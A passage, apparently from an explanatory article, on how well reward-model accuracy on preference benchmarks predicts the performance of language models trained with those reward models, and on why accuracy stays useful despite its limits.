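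Malik and colleagues later reported that accuracy on RewardBench 2 strongly predicts the results of best-of-n sampling. For reinforcement learning, they found that results also depend on whether the reward model and the language model come from the same family. The evidence for personalised tests is weaker, because scores on Personalized RewardBench had only low correlations with later performance, and the comparison covered only six reward models.

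*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) criticizes accuracy for counting every wrong ranking equally, since some errors do no harm in reinforcement learning and a few even help. It proposes versions of accuracy that give harmful errors more weight. These usually predicted the trained language models' performance better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

*R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write out their reasons before giving a verdict. Accuracy alone poorly predicted how well language models did after training. A score that also reflected whether the reasons were right had a correlation of 0.947 with performance on pairs from HelpSteer3, a preference dataset. If others can reproduce this result, it would suggest that right verdicts for the wrong reasons are a large part of why accuracy alone predicts performance poorly. The reasons can be checked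 only for models that state them, and stated reasons may not be the ones that determined the verdict.

### The case for counting correct picks

Accuracy remains useful because the alternatives are slow and expensive. Frick and colleagues had to train nine language models and collect votes for six days to compare nine reward models by their results. Researchers can now use their 16,038 human preference pairs to test any number of new reward models without further training or votes.

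Accuracy also makes reward models easy to compare. One model's scores may run from −5 to 5 and another's from 0 to 100, but 65% accuracy on the same pairs means the same for both. The results of training a language model with a reward model also depend on factors such as the starting language model and the training algorithm, so a disappointing result doesn't show that the reward model caused it.

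Accuracy is most useful for refuting claims about what a model has learned. Frick and colleagues tested a baseline that favours longer replies on pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer. It picked the correct answer 46% of the time overall and 31% of the time on programming problems, which rules out length as a stand-in for correctness on those pairs. The reward model InternLM2-7B-Reward scored 44% on the programming pairs, so it hadn't learned to recognise working code there. The language model trained on its preferences still came third of nine in the human votes, perhaps because most voters were asking about things other than programming.
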